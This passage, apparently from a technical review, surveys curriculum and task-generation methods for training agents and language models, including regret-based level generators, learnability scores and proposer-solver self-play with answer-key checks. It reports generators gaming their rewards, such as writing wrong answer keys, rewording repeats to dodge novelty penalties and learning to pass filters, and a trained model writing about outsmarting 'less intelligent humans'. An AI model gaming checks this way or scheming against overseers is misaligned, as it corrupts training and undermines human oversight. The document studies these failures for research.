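| Hard but solvable | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Impossible | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A generator rewarded for the solver's failure picks an impossible maze, where the solver's return is lowest. Rewarding it for high regret instead leads it to pick a hard but solvable maze, because an impossible maze has no regret however badly the solver does. The designers therefore don't have to write a rule that the target must be reachable.

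Regret is also a better standard for judging the solver. Suppose policy A gets a return of 0 on each of two levels, while policy B gets 100 on the first and −1 on the second. A has the better worst-case return, but its worst regret is 100 and B's is 1, so minimising the worst regret selects B.

Dennis and colleagues prove a more general result for returns that fall into two bands, success and failure, separated by a gap wider than either band. If some policy succeeds on every solvable level, then the policy with the smallest worst-case regret must do so too. A policy that succeeds on every solvable level always has a regret smaller than the gap, because its return is always in the same band as the best possible return. A policy that fails on even one solvable level has a worst-case regret at least as large as the gap.

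### PAIRED

The difficulty is that nobody knows the best achievable return on a maze that the generator has just invented. Dennis and colleagues' method, PAIRED, estimates it with a second agent, the antagonist, which trains on the same levels as the solver. Each round goes as follows:

1. The generator builds a level.
2. The solver and the antagonist each attempt it several times.
3. The program estimates regret as the antagonist's best return minus the solver's average return.
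4. The generator and the antagonist receive this estimate as their reward, and the solver receives its negative.

If the target is unreachable, neither agent gets any reward, and neither does the generator. If faster solutions earn more, the generator gets the most reward by choosing the easiest level that the antagonist can solve but the solver can't, much like Alice under the 2017 reward.

The researchers then tested the solvers on mazes that people had designed, using five training runs and ten trials per run. On Labyrinth, PAIRED succeeded in 40 per cent of trials, minimax training in 10 per cent and domain randomisation in none. On Maze, PAIRED succeeded in 18 per cent and the other two in none.

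This advantage has not held up well. In *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, 2026), a solver trained on random levels solved Labyrinth 51 per cent of the time, and PAIRED did about as well as random levels on the paper's standard mazes. The training set-ups differ, so the percentages aren't directly comparable. PAIRED also did poorly in *Is It the Curriculum or Just the Easy Start?* (Gilewicz, Galus and Wojdas, 2026), which compared 14 ways of choosing terrain for five simulated four-legged robots, using four sets of test levels per robot. PAIRED was among the best methods (those not significantly worse than the leader) in only one of the 20 comparisons.

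### Why regret estimates go wrong

PAIRED underestimates regret when the antagonist performs poorly. If the antagonist gets only 0.3 on the hard maze in the table above, the estimated regret falls from 0.7 to 0.1, the same as for the easy maze. If both agents fail, the estimate is 0 and the hard maze looks impossible. Mead and colleagues added a key and a locked door to the mazes, so that in some levels the solver has to fetch the key before it can reach the target. The antagonist had trained on the same levels as the solver and was just as unlikely to know how to use a key. PAIRED was therefore unlikely to generate levels that needed the key, and its solver did extremely poorly on test mazes that needed it.

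The generator is also hard to train. Mediratta, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary*, note that in a maze it has to set more than 169 parameters before it gets any reward, and that it often settles on a narrow set of designs. In a car-racing game, they found that the solver fell behind the antagonist early and never recovered. The generator could then produce regret with very simple tracks, and after 5 million steps the solver still couldn't drive round a plain circular one. The antagonist could easily drive these tracks, so a goal can be achievable and have high regret but still teach the solver nothing.

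Mediratta and colleagues proposed rewarding more varied designs and having the solver imitate the antagonist, much as OpenAI's Bob imitated Alice. These changes made PAIRED competitive in their tests. But in Gilewicz and colleagues' comparison, one-way imitation made little difference. When the two agents imitated each other, the method did best in every test on one robot but almost never succeeded on another.

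Dennis and colleagues' guarantee for the solver applies only at an equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing its policy alone. In *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design*, Monette, Letcher and colleagues (2025) argue that PAIRED is unlikely to reach one because both sides are neural networks. They replace the generator with a probability distribution over a fixed list of levels, add a bonus for spreading the probability out, and prove that training reaches a local equilibrium. The proof requires the score to be the true regret or the solver's negative return, and they relaxed some of its assumptions in their experiments to get better results.

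Many later systems draw random levels instead of training a generator. They store the levels with high estimated regret and train the solver on them again. This method is called prioritised level replay, and a variant called ACCEL also makes small random edits to the stored levels. One common estimate of regret, MaxMC, is the solver's best return so far on a level minus its current expected return. Another, positive value loss, measures how often and by how much the solver does better than expected.

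In *No Regrets*, Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) tested both estimates in a robot navigation task. They collected 2,500 levels, with the solver's success rates spread evenly from 0% to 100%. The estimates tended to rise with success rate, whereas true regret should generally fall. As a result, much of the replay was on levels the solver had already mastered.

They also scored levels by the solver's failure rate, 1 − p, where p is its success rate. When they drew only solvable levels, this score was close to true regret and the solver did very well. When they also allowed unsolvable levels, the solver did poorly because those levels got the highest scores.

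### Giving unsolved levels a score of zero

Mead and colleagues propose a new regret estimate together with a rule for removing impossible levels. The estimate, maximised negative advantage, needs no second agent. It uses the solver's own prediction V(s) of the return it will get from state s. Suppose the solver gets near the target, where V is 0.8, then takes a wrong turn and V drops to 0.1. If the first prediction was right, a return of about 0.8 was achievable and the solver threw most of it away. In an environment without randomness,

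regret ≥ max_t [ r₀ + γr₁ + … + γ^(t−1) r_(t−1) + γ^t V(s_t) ] − V(s₀),

where r_t is the reward at step t and γ discounts later rewards. The estimate averages drops of this kind over the whole attempt.

However, V is learned and may be too high. A solver might see the target two squares away and predict success, although a wall seals it off. When the prediction then drops sharply, this impossible level gets a high score. Mead and colleagues therefore multiply the estimate by C, which is 0 if the level has never been solved and 1 otherwise. They call a level with no successes "approximately unsolvable".

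They tested the new score with replay, with ACCEL and with their own learned generator, DEGen, which builds each part of a level only when the solver is about to see it. This lets the program reward the generator for each part instead of waiting until the level is finished. The table gives average success rates on human-designed levels over eight runs.

| Choice of training levels | Maze | Key and door | Key and door, larger levels | Sokoban |
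| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random | 0.76 | 0.52 | not tested | 0.00 |
| Replay, MaxMC | 0.83 | 0.29 | not tested | 0.36 |
| Replay, new score | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.43 | 0.36 |
| ACCEL, MaxMC | 0.86 | 0.72 | not tested | 0.51 |
| ACCEL, new score | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.31 | 0.21 |
| DEGen, new score | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.49 |

The new score made the biggest difference in the mazes with a key, where it raised replay's success rate from 29 to 84 per cent. But the comparison changes the regret estimate and the zero rule together, so it doesn't show how much the zero rule alone contributes. DEGen has a large lead only when the training levels are 21 × 21 squares. At 17 × 17, it scored 0.78 and replay scored 0.77. DEGen also takes about four times as long to train as the replay methods.

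In Sokoban, the player has to push every box onto a storage square, so a single unreachable box makes a level impossible. Most random levels are impossible. The new score did no better than MaxMC when used with replay, and much worse than MaxMC when used with ACCEL. Mead and colleagues suggest that MaxMC may work better when many of the levels that score above zero are already hard. Four of the 20 test levels went unsolved by every method.

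Repeated failure is only weak evidence that a level is impossible, so the zero rule also discards solvable levels that no solver has solved yet, giving them the same score as a sealed maze. A training set chosen by this rule contains only achievable levels, which helps precision, but it covers only levels that the solver has solved at least once. A level that requires a key, for example, scores zero until a solver opens the door, perhaps by accident.

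The loss may be temporary, because replay keeps drawing random levels and a similar one may turn up when the solver is better. A learned generator is more of a concern, because it gets no reward for such levels and may stop proposing them. More attempts per level would reduce the error but use more computing time.

### When regret can't fall any further

Even with a perfect measure of regret, the generator can end up choosing levels from which the solver can learn nothing more. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of two T-shaped mazes. The target is at the left end in one and the right end in the other, but the solver can't see which maze it is in. It gets a reward of 1 for choosing the correct end and −1 for choosing the wrong one.

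A policy made for one of these mazes scores 1. If the solver goes left with probability q, its regret is 2 − 2q when the target is on the left and 2q when it is on the right. Its worst-case regret is lowest at q = 0.5, so the solver can't do better than guess, and its regret stays at 1.

Suppose the generator can also build ordinary mazes, where the best return is 0.9 and regret can't exceed 0.9. It will keep choosing the T-mazes, because their regret is higher, even if the solver has hardly learned to navigate an ordinary maze. Beukman and colleagues call this regret stagnation. The T-mazes are all achievable, so a filter for impossible levels would not remove them.

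Their refinement runs the regret game in stages. Once the solver reaches the lowest possible worst-case regret, the program fixes the solver's behaviour in every situation that can arise on the levels the generator has been choosing. It then removes those levels and starts a new regret game on the rest. The solver keeps its original guarantee, and its worst-case regret on the remaining levels cannot rise.

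In one test, the solver chose among 64 levers, and the generator controlled whether it could see which one was correct. Ordinary regret training used almost only levels that hid the answer, where the solver could do no better than guess. When the answer was visible, this solver still did badly, while one trained with the refinement, ReMiDi, was always right. In a test with simulated robots, ordinary regret training kept selecting a guessing task, and the robots barely learned to walk. A four-legged robot scored 257 with ReMiDi and −50 without it.

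Beukman and colleagues designed these tests to produce stagnation, and they say it hasn't been a major problem in most earlier benchmarks. This is partly because a single policy can often do well on every level, and partly because inaccurate regret estimates lead to the same levels being selected less consistently. ReMiDi also requires knowing which situations can arise on which levels, and this is often impractical.

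*Training Stability under Adaptive Curricula* (Obando-Ceron, Mayor and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result in a less artificial setting, using replay in Kinetix, a large collection of simulated physics tasks. In the most complex version, replay kept giving high priority to levels that the solver rarely solved. The paper doesn't claim that the regret on these levels was irreducible, and suggests that the solver's network may have become less able to learn. With limits on the size of the network's weights and a different way of predicting returns, the solver did better under the same rule for choosing levels. A level may therefore look impossible only because the network is in poor condition, which is another reason not to treat repeated failure as proof of impossibility.

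### Learnability

Rutherford and colleagues avoid estimating the best achievable return. They score each level by its learnability,

p(1 − p),

where p is again the solver's success rate. One way to read this is that p is the chance of an attempt that gives the solver something to learn from, and 1 − p is how much room it has to improve. The score is highest, at 0.25, when the solver succeeds half the time. If we treat the solver's returns in the three mazes above as success rates, the easy maze scores 0.09, the hard one 0.16 and the impossible one 0. Learnability therefore picks the same maze as regret.

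Sampling for Learnability typically draws 5,000 random levels and has the solver attempt them. It keeps the 1,000 with the highest learnability scores and mixes these with new random levels in training. In robot navigation, it did better than domain randomisation, replay and ACCEL, particularly on the levels where each method did worst.

Learnability has the same flaw as the zero rule. A solvable level on which the solver always fails scores 0, although its true regret may be the highest of all. In Mead and colleagues' tests, this method reached 68 per cent on the mazes with a key, well below the result for the new regret score. It reached only 2 per cent in Sokoban, perhaps because the solver fails on nearly every random level, which leaves almost nothing to rank. Learnability doesn't prevent stagnation either, because a solver that guesses in the T-mazes succeeds half the time, which gives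 those mazes the maximum score.

Results on four-legged robots were also mixed. With ordinary replay, learnability was among the best methods in 5 of the 20 comparisons, while positive value loss never was. With a version of ACCEL, the two were about equal, with learnability among the best in 4 and positive value loss in 5. A hand-designed curriculum did best, ranking among the best methods in 13. This curriculum moves a robot to harder terrain when at least half its attempts succeed and to easier terrain when it doesn't get far enough.

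Gilewicz and colleagues chose the range of terrain in advance so that random levels would be neither trivial nor mostly unsolvable for one of the robots. This probably reduced how much a regret score could help with that robot. But the range suited some of the other robots badly. On three of them, no method solved more than 5 per cent of the levels at full difficulty, and nobody knows how many of those levels are possible.

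Learnability remains popular because it is easy to calculate. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) uses it for complex environments where exact regret cannot be calculated, and systems in which language models write the tasks often use similar rewards based on solve rates. Learnability was designed for tasks with only two outcomes. Monette and colleagues note that p(1 − p) is the variance of a result that is either 0 or 1, so they extend learnability to graded returns by using the variance of the solver's returns.

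### Achievable tasks that nobody should set

Regret can keep a generator away from impossible tasks without a handwritten rule, at least when it is estimated well, but it does not exclude achievable tasks that are unacceptable. Suppose a fourth maze has only one route to the target, through a room where people are working. The best achievable return is 0.9, and the solver gets 0.1 because it has never practised crossing such a room. The regret is 0.8, so the generator would choose this maze over all the others. Learnability would also score it positively, and the zero rule would accept it after a single success.

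The designers could subtract 2 from the return whenever the solver enters the room. The best policy would then be to stay out and get 0, so the generator could earn regret only while the solver still went in. Setting the maze would train the solver to stay out, but only because the designers had already decided that the room was off limits.

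## Checking tasks written by language models

In the mazes and terrain of the last section, the generator set the layout, but the simulator checked whether the solver had succeeded. A language model can write the whole task, including the test for success. It might write a maths problem together with its answer, or instructions for using an app together with a program that checks the result. This gives a far larger goal space than any list of parameters, but the test can be wrong even when the task looks sensible.

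A typical round of this proposer-solver training has four steps:

1. The generator (the "proposer" in most of these papers) writes a task and a reference answer, or a program that checks answers.
2. A program applies the designers' checks to the task.
3. The solver attempts the task several times, and the program compares each attempt with the reference.
4. The solver earns a reward for each attempt that matches, and the generator earns more when fewer of them do.

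Often both roles start as copies of the same language model.

### How a wrong answer key earns a reward

Zhao and colleagues give Absolute Zero's generator the reward

r = 1 − s if 0 < s < 1, and r = 0 if s = 0 or s = 1,

where s is the share of the solver's attempts that match the reference. The generator therefore gets nothing for a task that the solver never solves, which removes the obvious incentive to write impossible ones. But a solver can match a wrong reference by accident.

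Suppose the generator writes a maths problem whose true answer is 12 but records the answer as 10. The solver makes 8 attempts, each with a 0.05 chance of reaching 10 by mistake. The chance of at least one match is 1 − 0.95⁸, or about 34 per cent. When that happens, the average solve rate is 0.05 / 0.34, or about 0.15, so the generator's reward is about 0.85. The table compares this task with some sound ones.

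| Task | Chance that an attempt matches | Chance of any reward | Average reward when there is one | Average reward overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right key, fairly easy | 0.80 | 83% | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| Right key, medium | 0.50 | 99% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Right key, very hard | 0.05 | 34% | 0.85 | 0.29 |
| Wrong key | 0.05 | 34% | 0.85 | 0.29 |

The last two rows are the same because the reward depends only on how often attempts match, not on why they fail. If each attempt matches with probability p, the average reward over 8 attempts is (1 − p) − (1 − p)⁸.

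The task with the wrong key also becomes relatively more rewarding for the generator as training goes on. Once the solver gets the medium task right 90 per cent of the time, the generator's average reward for that task falls from 0.50 to 0.10. Better arithmetic doesn't make the solver more likely to answer 10, so the average reward for the task with the wrong key stays at about 0.29. Unless some check catches tasks with wrong keys, training will tend to produce more of them.

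Wrong answer keys also harm the solver. Many of these systems use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which scores each attempt by how many standard deviations its reward lies above or below the average for that task. If one attempt in 8 matches the wrong key, that attempt scores +2.6 and the others score −0.4 each. Training then strongly reinforces the mistake and discourages the correct reasoning.

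### Format, execution and determinism

Checks take the least compute when an ordinary program can carry them out. Each task in Absolute Zero consists of a Python program, an input and an output, and the solver has to supply the missing part. When the task is to predict the output, the generator writes only the program and the input, and Python runs them to find the answer, so the generator can't supply a wrong one. When the task is to find an input, the system runs the program on the solver's suggestion and accepts any input that gives the right output.

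After confirming that it can read the proposal, the system makes three checks. The program must run without an error and return something. It must not use certain Python modules, such as `sys` and `shutil`, that could damage the computer running it. It must also give the same output on two runs, since a program with random outputs has no single correct answer. Two runs can miss occasional randomness. A program with two possible outputs, one appearing a tenth of the time, passes this check 82 per cent of the time (0.9² + 0.1²).

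Only the list of barred modules, among these checks, concerns acceptability, and it protects the computer rather than controlling what the solver learns. Zhao and colleagues report that a Llama model trained this way wrote in its reasoning about outsmarting "intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". They say such systems still need human oversight.

In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) tested what happens without the execution and determinism checks. In their version, the solver predicts the output of Python programs. They rewarded it either for the correct output or for agreement, the share of its 16 attempts that gave the same answer. They then repeated the experiment in a small invented programming language with 15 operations on whole numbers, which can't produce ambiguous outputs. The table gives accuracy on test tasks.

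| Checks | Solver's reward | Python | Invented language |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | | 0.14 | 0.53 |
| On | Correct output | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| On | Agreement | 0.67 | 0.60 to 0.63 |
| Off | Correct output | 0.002 to 0.006 | 0.50 to 0.58 |
| Off | Agreement | 0.002 to 0.007 | 0.18 to 0.38 |

Without the checks, every Python solver ended up far worse than it started. Solvers rewarded for agreement among their attempts learned to give the same answer every time, and within about 200 steps they had nearly perfect agreement and almost no accuracy. This happened sooner when the generator used the true outputs to measure difficulty. Pu and colleagues think this is because the generator then wrote cleaner programs, on which the attempts could agree more easily. Solvers rewarded for correct outputs failed because the generator began to write programs whose output depended on incidental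 details, such as how Python displays a decimal, so there was no stable answer to learn.

Pu and colleagues conclude that these checks matter more than the choice of reward. The evidence for this is strong in Python, but in the invented language a solver rewarded for correct outputs stayed near its starting level without the checks, so the reward mattered there too. Their generator also had a worse incentive than Absolute Zero's. It received a reward of 1 − s even when s was 0, so its reward was highest for tasks that nobody could answer. The experiment doesn't show whether Absolute Zero's rule would have slowed the collapse.

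They also tried letting a fixed share of the failing programs through. At 5 per cent, the solver's agreement on its training tasks moved well away from its accuracy, but accuracy on similar test tasks hardly changed (0.668, against 0.674 with strict checks). That test accuracy was still 0.651 at 20 per cent, but only 0.004 at 40 per cent. A broader average over several kinds of test stayed near its starting value even at 40 per cent, so a team that watched only that average would have missed the collapse. When a run began with strict checks and let 5 per cent through only after step 150, accuracy fell to 0.481 by step 500, far below the run with 5 per cent from the start. This is hard to fit with the other results, but it may just be variation between runs.

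### Checking the reference answer

Most questions written in words can't be checked by running a program, so designers need another way to confirm the answer key. *Search Self-play* (2025) describes a system for training models to look things up. The system avoids part of the problem by first drawing an answer from a fixed set. A generator then searches for evidence and writes a question that leads to that answer. Next, a model tries to answer the question using only the material the generator found, and the system rejects the question if the model can't.

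This shows that the evidence supports the answer, but not that it is the only correct answer. Suppose the answer is Vienna and the generator asks which European capital lies on the Danube. A model that has only pages about Vienna will answer correctly. A solver that searches the whole web may reply Budapest, which is also correct, and get no reward. Starting from a fixed set of answers also limits coverage, as *SearchMaster* (2026) points out, since the generator can't ask about anything outside that set.

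Specialised software can sometimes work out the answer to a task independently. In *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play*, Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026) train a model, OPT-Zero, to turn practical problems, such as how much of each product a factory should make, into equations and code. The generator describes a problem in words and writes the equations and the code to solve them. An established optimisation program, such as Gurobi, solves the equations separately, and its result becomes the reference answer. The generator gets no reward if the equations have no solution or allow unlimited profit, and a reduced reward if they are sound but its own code gives a different result.

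The remaining weakness is that nothing directly checks whether the description, which is all the solver is given, matches the equations. For example, the equations might limit a bakery to 100 kilograms of flour while the description omits the limit. Gurobi would then solve the equations correctly, but its answer would be wrong for the problem described. OPT-Zero catches many such cases indirectly because it discards any problem where none of the solver's attempts matches Gurobi's answer. But it counts any value within 1 per cent of that answer as a match, so a few faulty problems could still get through by luck.

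### Agreement among solvers

When there is no outside source for the answer, a system can have the solver attempt the question several times and check whether its answers agree. *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) takes the solver's most common answer to a maths question as the reference. The generator's reward is highest when half of the attempts give this answer. The solver trains only on questions where between about 30% and 80% of attempts give it, to exclude those that are too easy or too hard.

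An ambiguous question also splits the solver's answers. Li and colleagues audited R-Zero and found that only 39.5 per cent of its questions were valid by the fifth round. Among the questions that passed this filter, only 27.64 per cent were valid. The filter was supposed to choose questions of the right difficulty, but it left the training set with a smaller share of valid ones.

*Program-Verified Self-Evolution for Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that the estimated accuracy of the labels R-Zero generated for its own questions also fell, from 79 to 63 per cent. In VisPlay, a similar system for questions about images, it fell from 72 to 61 per cent over three rounds as the generator grew stronger. A valid question can still get a wrong label, because the solver may make the same mistake in most of its attempts.

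To measure the effect of invalid questions, Li and colleagues made two training sets of 1,273 questions, 766 of which were valid and appeared in both. The other 507 were invalid in the original set, and GPT-5.6-Sol, a much stronger model, repaired them for the second. The solver averaged 49.91 per cent on seven maths tests after training on the repaired set, 46.54 after training on the original set, and 46.17 before training, so the invalid questions cancelled nearly all the benefit of training. Some of the improvement may come from the stronger model's better writing, although it was told to keep the subject the same and change the difficulty as little as possible.

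*Skill Self-Play* (Huang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses agreement to test a reference answer that the generator has already written. For tasks in which a model has to call software tools correctly, the solver makes 10 attempts, and its majority answer has to match the generator's. If a majority means more than half, the wrong key in the example above, which each attempt matches with probability 0.05, would pass about 3 times in a million. But a correct task that the solver gets right 30 per cent of the time would pass only about 5 per cent of the time. The rule therefore excludes most of the hard tasks along with the broken ones, and it still accepts a wrong key if the solver usually makes the same mistake.

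### Dropping a task or changing the reward

All these checks filter tasks after the generator has written them. Some only drop the tasks that fail, so that the solver doesn't train on them. Others also reduce the generator's reward for writing them.

| System | Check | Drops the task? | Effect on the generator's reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Absolute Zero | Program runs, uses permitted modules and repeats its output | Yes | Penalty of 1 |
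| Absolute Zero | Solver succeeds sometimes but not always | No | Set to 0 if it fails |
| R-Zero | Agreement between about 0.3 and 0.8 | Yes | None from the cut-offs; highest at 0.5 |
| OPT-Zero | Equations have a finite best solution | Yes | Set to 0 if it fails |
| OPT-Zero | Solver succeeds sometimes but not always | Yes | None |
| Skill Self-Play | Format, task-specific rules and majority answer | Yes | Set to 0 if it fails |

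If a filter only removes bad tasks from the training set, it doesn't train the generator to stop writing them. The wrong key above would still earn the generator 0.29 on average, even if the solver never trained on it. Suppose a filter removes nine in ten bad tasks and no good ones. If the bad share of proposals rises from 20 to 70 per cent, the bad share of the training set still rises from about 2 to 19 per cent.

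Reducing the generator's reward when a task fails a check can train it to write better tasks, but it can also train it to produce bad tasks that the check misses. To discourage repetition, R-Zero groups questions with similar wording and penalises the generator for large groups. Li and colleagues found that three types of question still made up 59.5 per cent of a sample from the fifth round. The penalty had treated the largest type as 22 separate groups because the questions used different words and numbers. A generator can thus avoid most of the penalty by rewording the same problem.

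This makes execution a good basis for a reward, since the generator can earn the reward only by writing a program that runs. Rewarding the generator for another model's approval is riskier, because training may find tasks that the model wrongly approves. A designer with two imperfect checks could use one in the reward and the other only to drop tasks. Training would not directly push the generator to pass the second check, so that check would more reliably show what the first one misses.

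If invalid tasks and valid but trivial tasks both earn 0, training does not favor the trivial ones over the invalid ones. Absolute Zero separates them by treating a proposal that fails its checks as badly formatted, which carries a 1-point penalty.

Li and colleagues' own system, R-Quest, does something similar. Before self-training begins, they teach the solver to reply "INVALID" to flawed questions, using examples that GPT-5.6-Sol has labelled. During self-training, the solver judges each new question nine times. If u is the share of replies that call it invalid, the generator's reward is

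- ½ − u, which is negative, if u is more than one half;
- min(s, 1 − s) otherwise, provided the question is new.

A copy of the original model decides whether a question is new by comparing it with 8 others from the same batch and checking whether any of them poses the same underlying problem, even in different words. A question passes about 43 per cent of the time if 10 per cent of the batch is of the same type, and about 6 per cent of the time if 30 per cent is.

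After ten rounds, R-Quest's solver scored 5.75 points above the untrained model on the maths tests, while R-Zero's scored 11.57 points below it. The difference reflects the combined effects of the validity check, the novelty check and the solver's extra training. The extra training alone raised the score by less than 1 point, so most of the improvement came later. R-Quest depends on a stronger model for its first examples, and its solver may be poor at recognising kinds of flaw missing from those examples.

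A generator needs to be rewarded for more than validity. OPT-Zero's generator gets a higher reward for problems whose parts depend on one another, such as those in which several constraints share the same variables. The target adjusts to resemble problems that are moderately hard for the solver. When Jiang and colleagues replaced this with a reward of 1 for a correct problem and 0 for anything else, average accuracy over six test sets fell from 81.6 to 76.7 per cent. When they stopped training the generator, it fell to 75.1 per cent. OPT-Zero's generator also isn't rewarded directly for the solver's failures, so a misleading description doesn't increase its reward.

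Skill Self-Play also guides the generator before it writes. It keeps a library of "skills", each with rules, hints, examples and checking code for one type of task. Half the solver's training tasks come from these skills and half from free exploration, and the system turns good discoveries into new skills. This restores some of the advantages of a designed goal space without fixing the space permanently. On tool-use tests, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 60.2 per cent before training, 64.1 after ordinary self-play with filtering, and 66.7 with the skills. An 8-billion-parameter Ministral model scored 20.7, 20.8 and 63.6 respectively. Without the skills, it wrote so few valid tasks that filtering left almost nothing useful to learn from.

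### Acting before writing the task

*Explorer-Zero* reuses the idea behind Alice, the generator that had to reach each goal before setting it. Its tasks take many steps, such as finding and moving objects in a simulated house or using several phone apps. The generator first explores, then states what it will do and does it. It then describes the task in a sentence, and the system saves the final state. The solver starts from the same initial state, is given only the sentence, and succeeds if it makes the same relevant changes as the generator.

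As with Alice, every saved state is achievable. However, OpenAI's Bob received the target positions, whereas Explorer-Zero's solver receives a description that may not match the saved state. In one example, the generator reported that it had created a playlist and added songs to it, but the system saved the state before the generator had added any. This was an intermediate step, and a solver making the playlist would pass through the empty state anyway. If the final description had the same mistake, the solver would be tested against a different state from the one described, so the task would have a wrong key even though the saved state is achievable.

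A filter removes some of these errors. It keeps a task only if the generator submitted a description, none of the intermediate steps repeats another, and every app or object in the description appeared while the generator was acting. This would catch a description that mentions a fridge the generator never used, but not "put the plate in the fridge" if the generator had taken the plate out. The generator earns nothing for a task that fails the filter, and the share of tasks that pass rose from about 45 to 80 per cent during training.

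The table gives success rates for three versions of the system, with the larger of its two models on the phone apps.

| Version | House | Science lab | Phone apps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Generator writes tasks without acting | 59.3% | 4.8% | 29.5% |
| Generator acts first | 65.7% | 24.7% | 45.8% |
| Generator acts first, with credit for intermediate steps | 84.3% | 42.9% | 59.7% |

The version that didn't act had no saved state to test against, so it used the final state that the solver's attempts reached most often, much as R-Zero uses the most common answer. The improvement from acting first therefore comes from both more realistic tasks and a better test. The largest improvement was in the science lab, where it may be hard to tell from a description of the room what is possible.

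The solver earns partial credit for reaching the intermediate steps, so it can learn from a task that it never finishes. The generator also earns 0.3 for each step it declares and 0.3 for each kind of action it uses. With three steps and four kinds of action it earns 2.1, more than the maximum of 1 for difficulty. On the phone apps, a larger share of its actions contributed to the final task when it earned credit for steps than when it didn't, even though this credit could encourage it to pad its tasks. According to the paper, the checks measure whether the solver completed a task, not whether the task is safe or appropriate.

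### Rewarding usefulness instead of difficulty

Even when every answer can be checked correctly, a task's difficulty may be a poor guide to whether it is worth practising. A solver may fail half its attempts at each of two programming tasks, one because it needs careful reasoning and the other because it involves an obscure formatting rule. In Absolute Zero, training the generator to write difficult tasks improved results only slightly. Zhao and colleagues' model averaged 46.8 per cent on maths and coding tests with this training and 45.4 per cent without it.

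*CompassPlay* (2026) rewards the generator for tasks that move the solver in a useful direction. The designers supply some reference problems that represent what they want the solver to learn. For each new task with a verified solution, the system calculates a gradient g, which describes how small changes to the solver's parameters would affect its error on that task. It does the same for the reference problems to get g_ref. The generator's reward is the cosine of the angle between them,

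r = (g · g_ref) / (‖g‖ ‖g_ref‖).

This score is close to 1 if practising the task should also reduce the error on the reference problems, 0 if it should make no difference, and negative if it should increase the error. With only two parameters and g_ref = (1, 0), a task with gradient (0.8, 0.6) scores 0.8 and one with gradient (0, 1) scores 0, even if the solver succeeds equally often at both. The score only estimates a task's usefulness, because it predicts the effect of one very small training step.

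CompassPlay replaces Absolute Zero's difficulty reward with this one and uses 32 maths problems as the reference. It keeps the checks on the programs and still gives no positive reward for tasks that the solver always or never gets right. Average accuracy rose from 56.9 to 58.4 per cent on coding and from 47.7 to 50.4 per cent on maths. The maths gain is fairly uncertain, because each method was run three times and maths results varied by nearly 3 points between runs. CompassPlay also needs about a third more computing time. With about the same computing time for both methods, it led by 1 point on coding and 0.7 on maths. Rewarding usefulness seems sound to me in principle, but these gains are modest.

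Like Racanière and colleagues' sample of desired goals, the reference problems let designers specify what they want without listing every task. But the generator can earn rewards by copying them. In an experiment with mathematical proofs, the generator was given a theorem and rewarded for writing another whose proof had a similar gradient. By the 75th round, 96 per cent of its eligible theorems were near-copies of the one it was given, many with only the names changed. Multiplying the reward by a measure of novelty cut that share to below 0.5 per cent. With that correction, CompassPlay matched the difficulty reward in the number of target theorems proved and used 40 per cent less computing time.

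Designers who want a system to keep finding new kinds of task may not have reference problems. *OMNI* (2023) uses a language model to judge which of the tasks an agent could learn are also interesting, since nobody has a formula for what people find interesting. This worked better than sampling tasks uniformly or by learning progress alone. *OMNI-EPIC* (2024) extends the idea to tasks that language models write as code, including the simulated world and the test for success. A model compares each new task with similar earlier ones and rejects it if it adds nothing interesting. This can stop a generator from repeatedly producing variations on one obstacle course, but an interesting task can still have a faulty success test.

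## Measuring filter errors and lost coverage

A post-hoc filter can lower precision by passing an impossible or unacceptable goal, or lower coverage by rejecting a good one. The share of goals it rejects doesn't show how often it makes either mistake.

### How many bad goals get through

Let b be the share of the generator's goals that are bad, c the catch rate (the share of bad goals that the filter rejects), and r the false rejection rate (the share of good goals that it rejects). Of all the goals generated, a share b(1 − c) are bad and pass, and a share (1 − b)(1 − r) are good and pass. So the bad share of the goals that pass is

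b(1 − c) / [ b(1 − c) + (1 − b)(1 − r) ].

Take 10,000 goals for the block table, with b = 5 per cent, c = 95 per cent and r = 5 per cent.

| | Passed | Rejected | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Good | 9,025 | 475 | 9,500 |
| Bad | 25 | 475 | 500 |
| Total | 9,050 | 950 | 10,000 |

Only 25 of the 9,050 goals that pass (about 0.28 per cent) are bad. However, half of the rejected goals are good, because good goals far outnumbered bad ones before filtering.

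These results depend heavily on the generator. The next table keeps r at 5 per cent and changes the goals.

| Generator's goals | Bad share, b | Catch rate, c | Bad share of goals that pass |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 5% | 95% | 0.28% |
| More bad goals of the same kinds | 50% | 95% | 5% |
| More bad goals, mostly of kinds the filter misses | 50% | 50% | 34% |

The catch rate can fall without anyone changing the filter, because it is an average over different kinds of bad goal, whose proportions can change. For example, a filter might catch 99 per cent of bad goals with a block on the floor, but only 20 per cent of those that leave a block hanging over the table's edge. Its average catch rate would be 95 per cent if the overhanging kind made up 5 per cent of the bad goals, but 50 per cent if it made up 62 per cent.

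An adversarial generator is likely to move in this direction, because training it against a filter favours the bad goals that the filter misses. A filter that did well on ordinary goals can therefore fail on the goals such a generator learns to produce. (Penalties can fail too, as Alice's does once Bob has nearly mastered the permitted goals.) Designers need to test the filter on goals from a generator trained against it, and to keep testing, because quality can decline over many rounds, as the accuracy of R-Zero's labels did.

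### Losing rare goals

A low false rejection rate can hide a large loss of coverage. Suppose that 100 of the 9,500 good goals above are tall towers, and that the filter rejects 95 of them because it misclassifies them as stacks about to topple. If it also rejects 380 of the other 9,400 good goals, its false rejection rate is still 5 per cent (475 of 9,500), but the solver has only five tall towers left to practise on.

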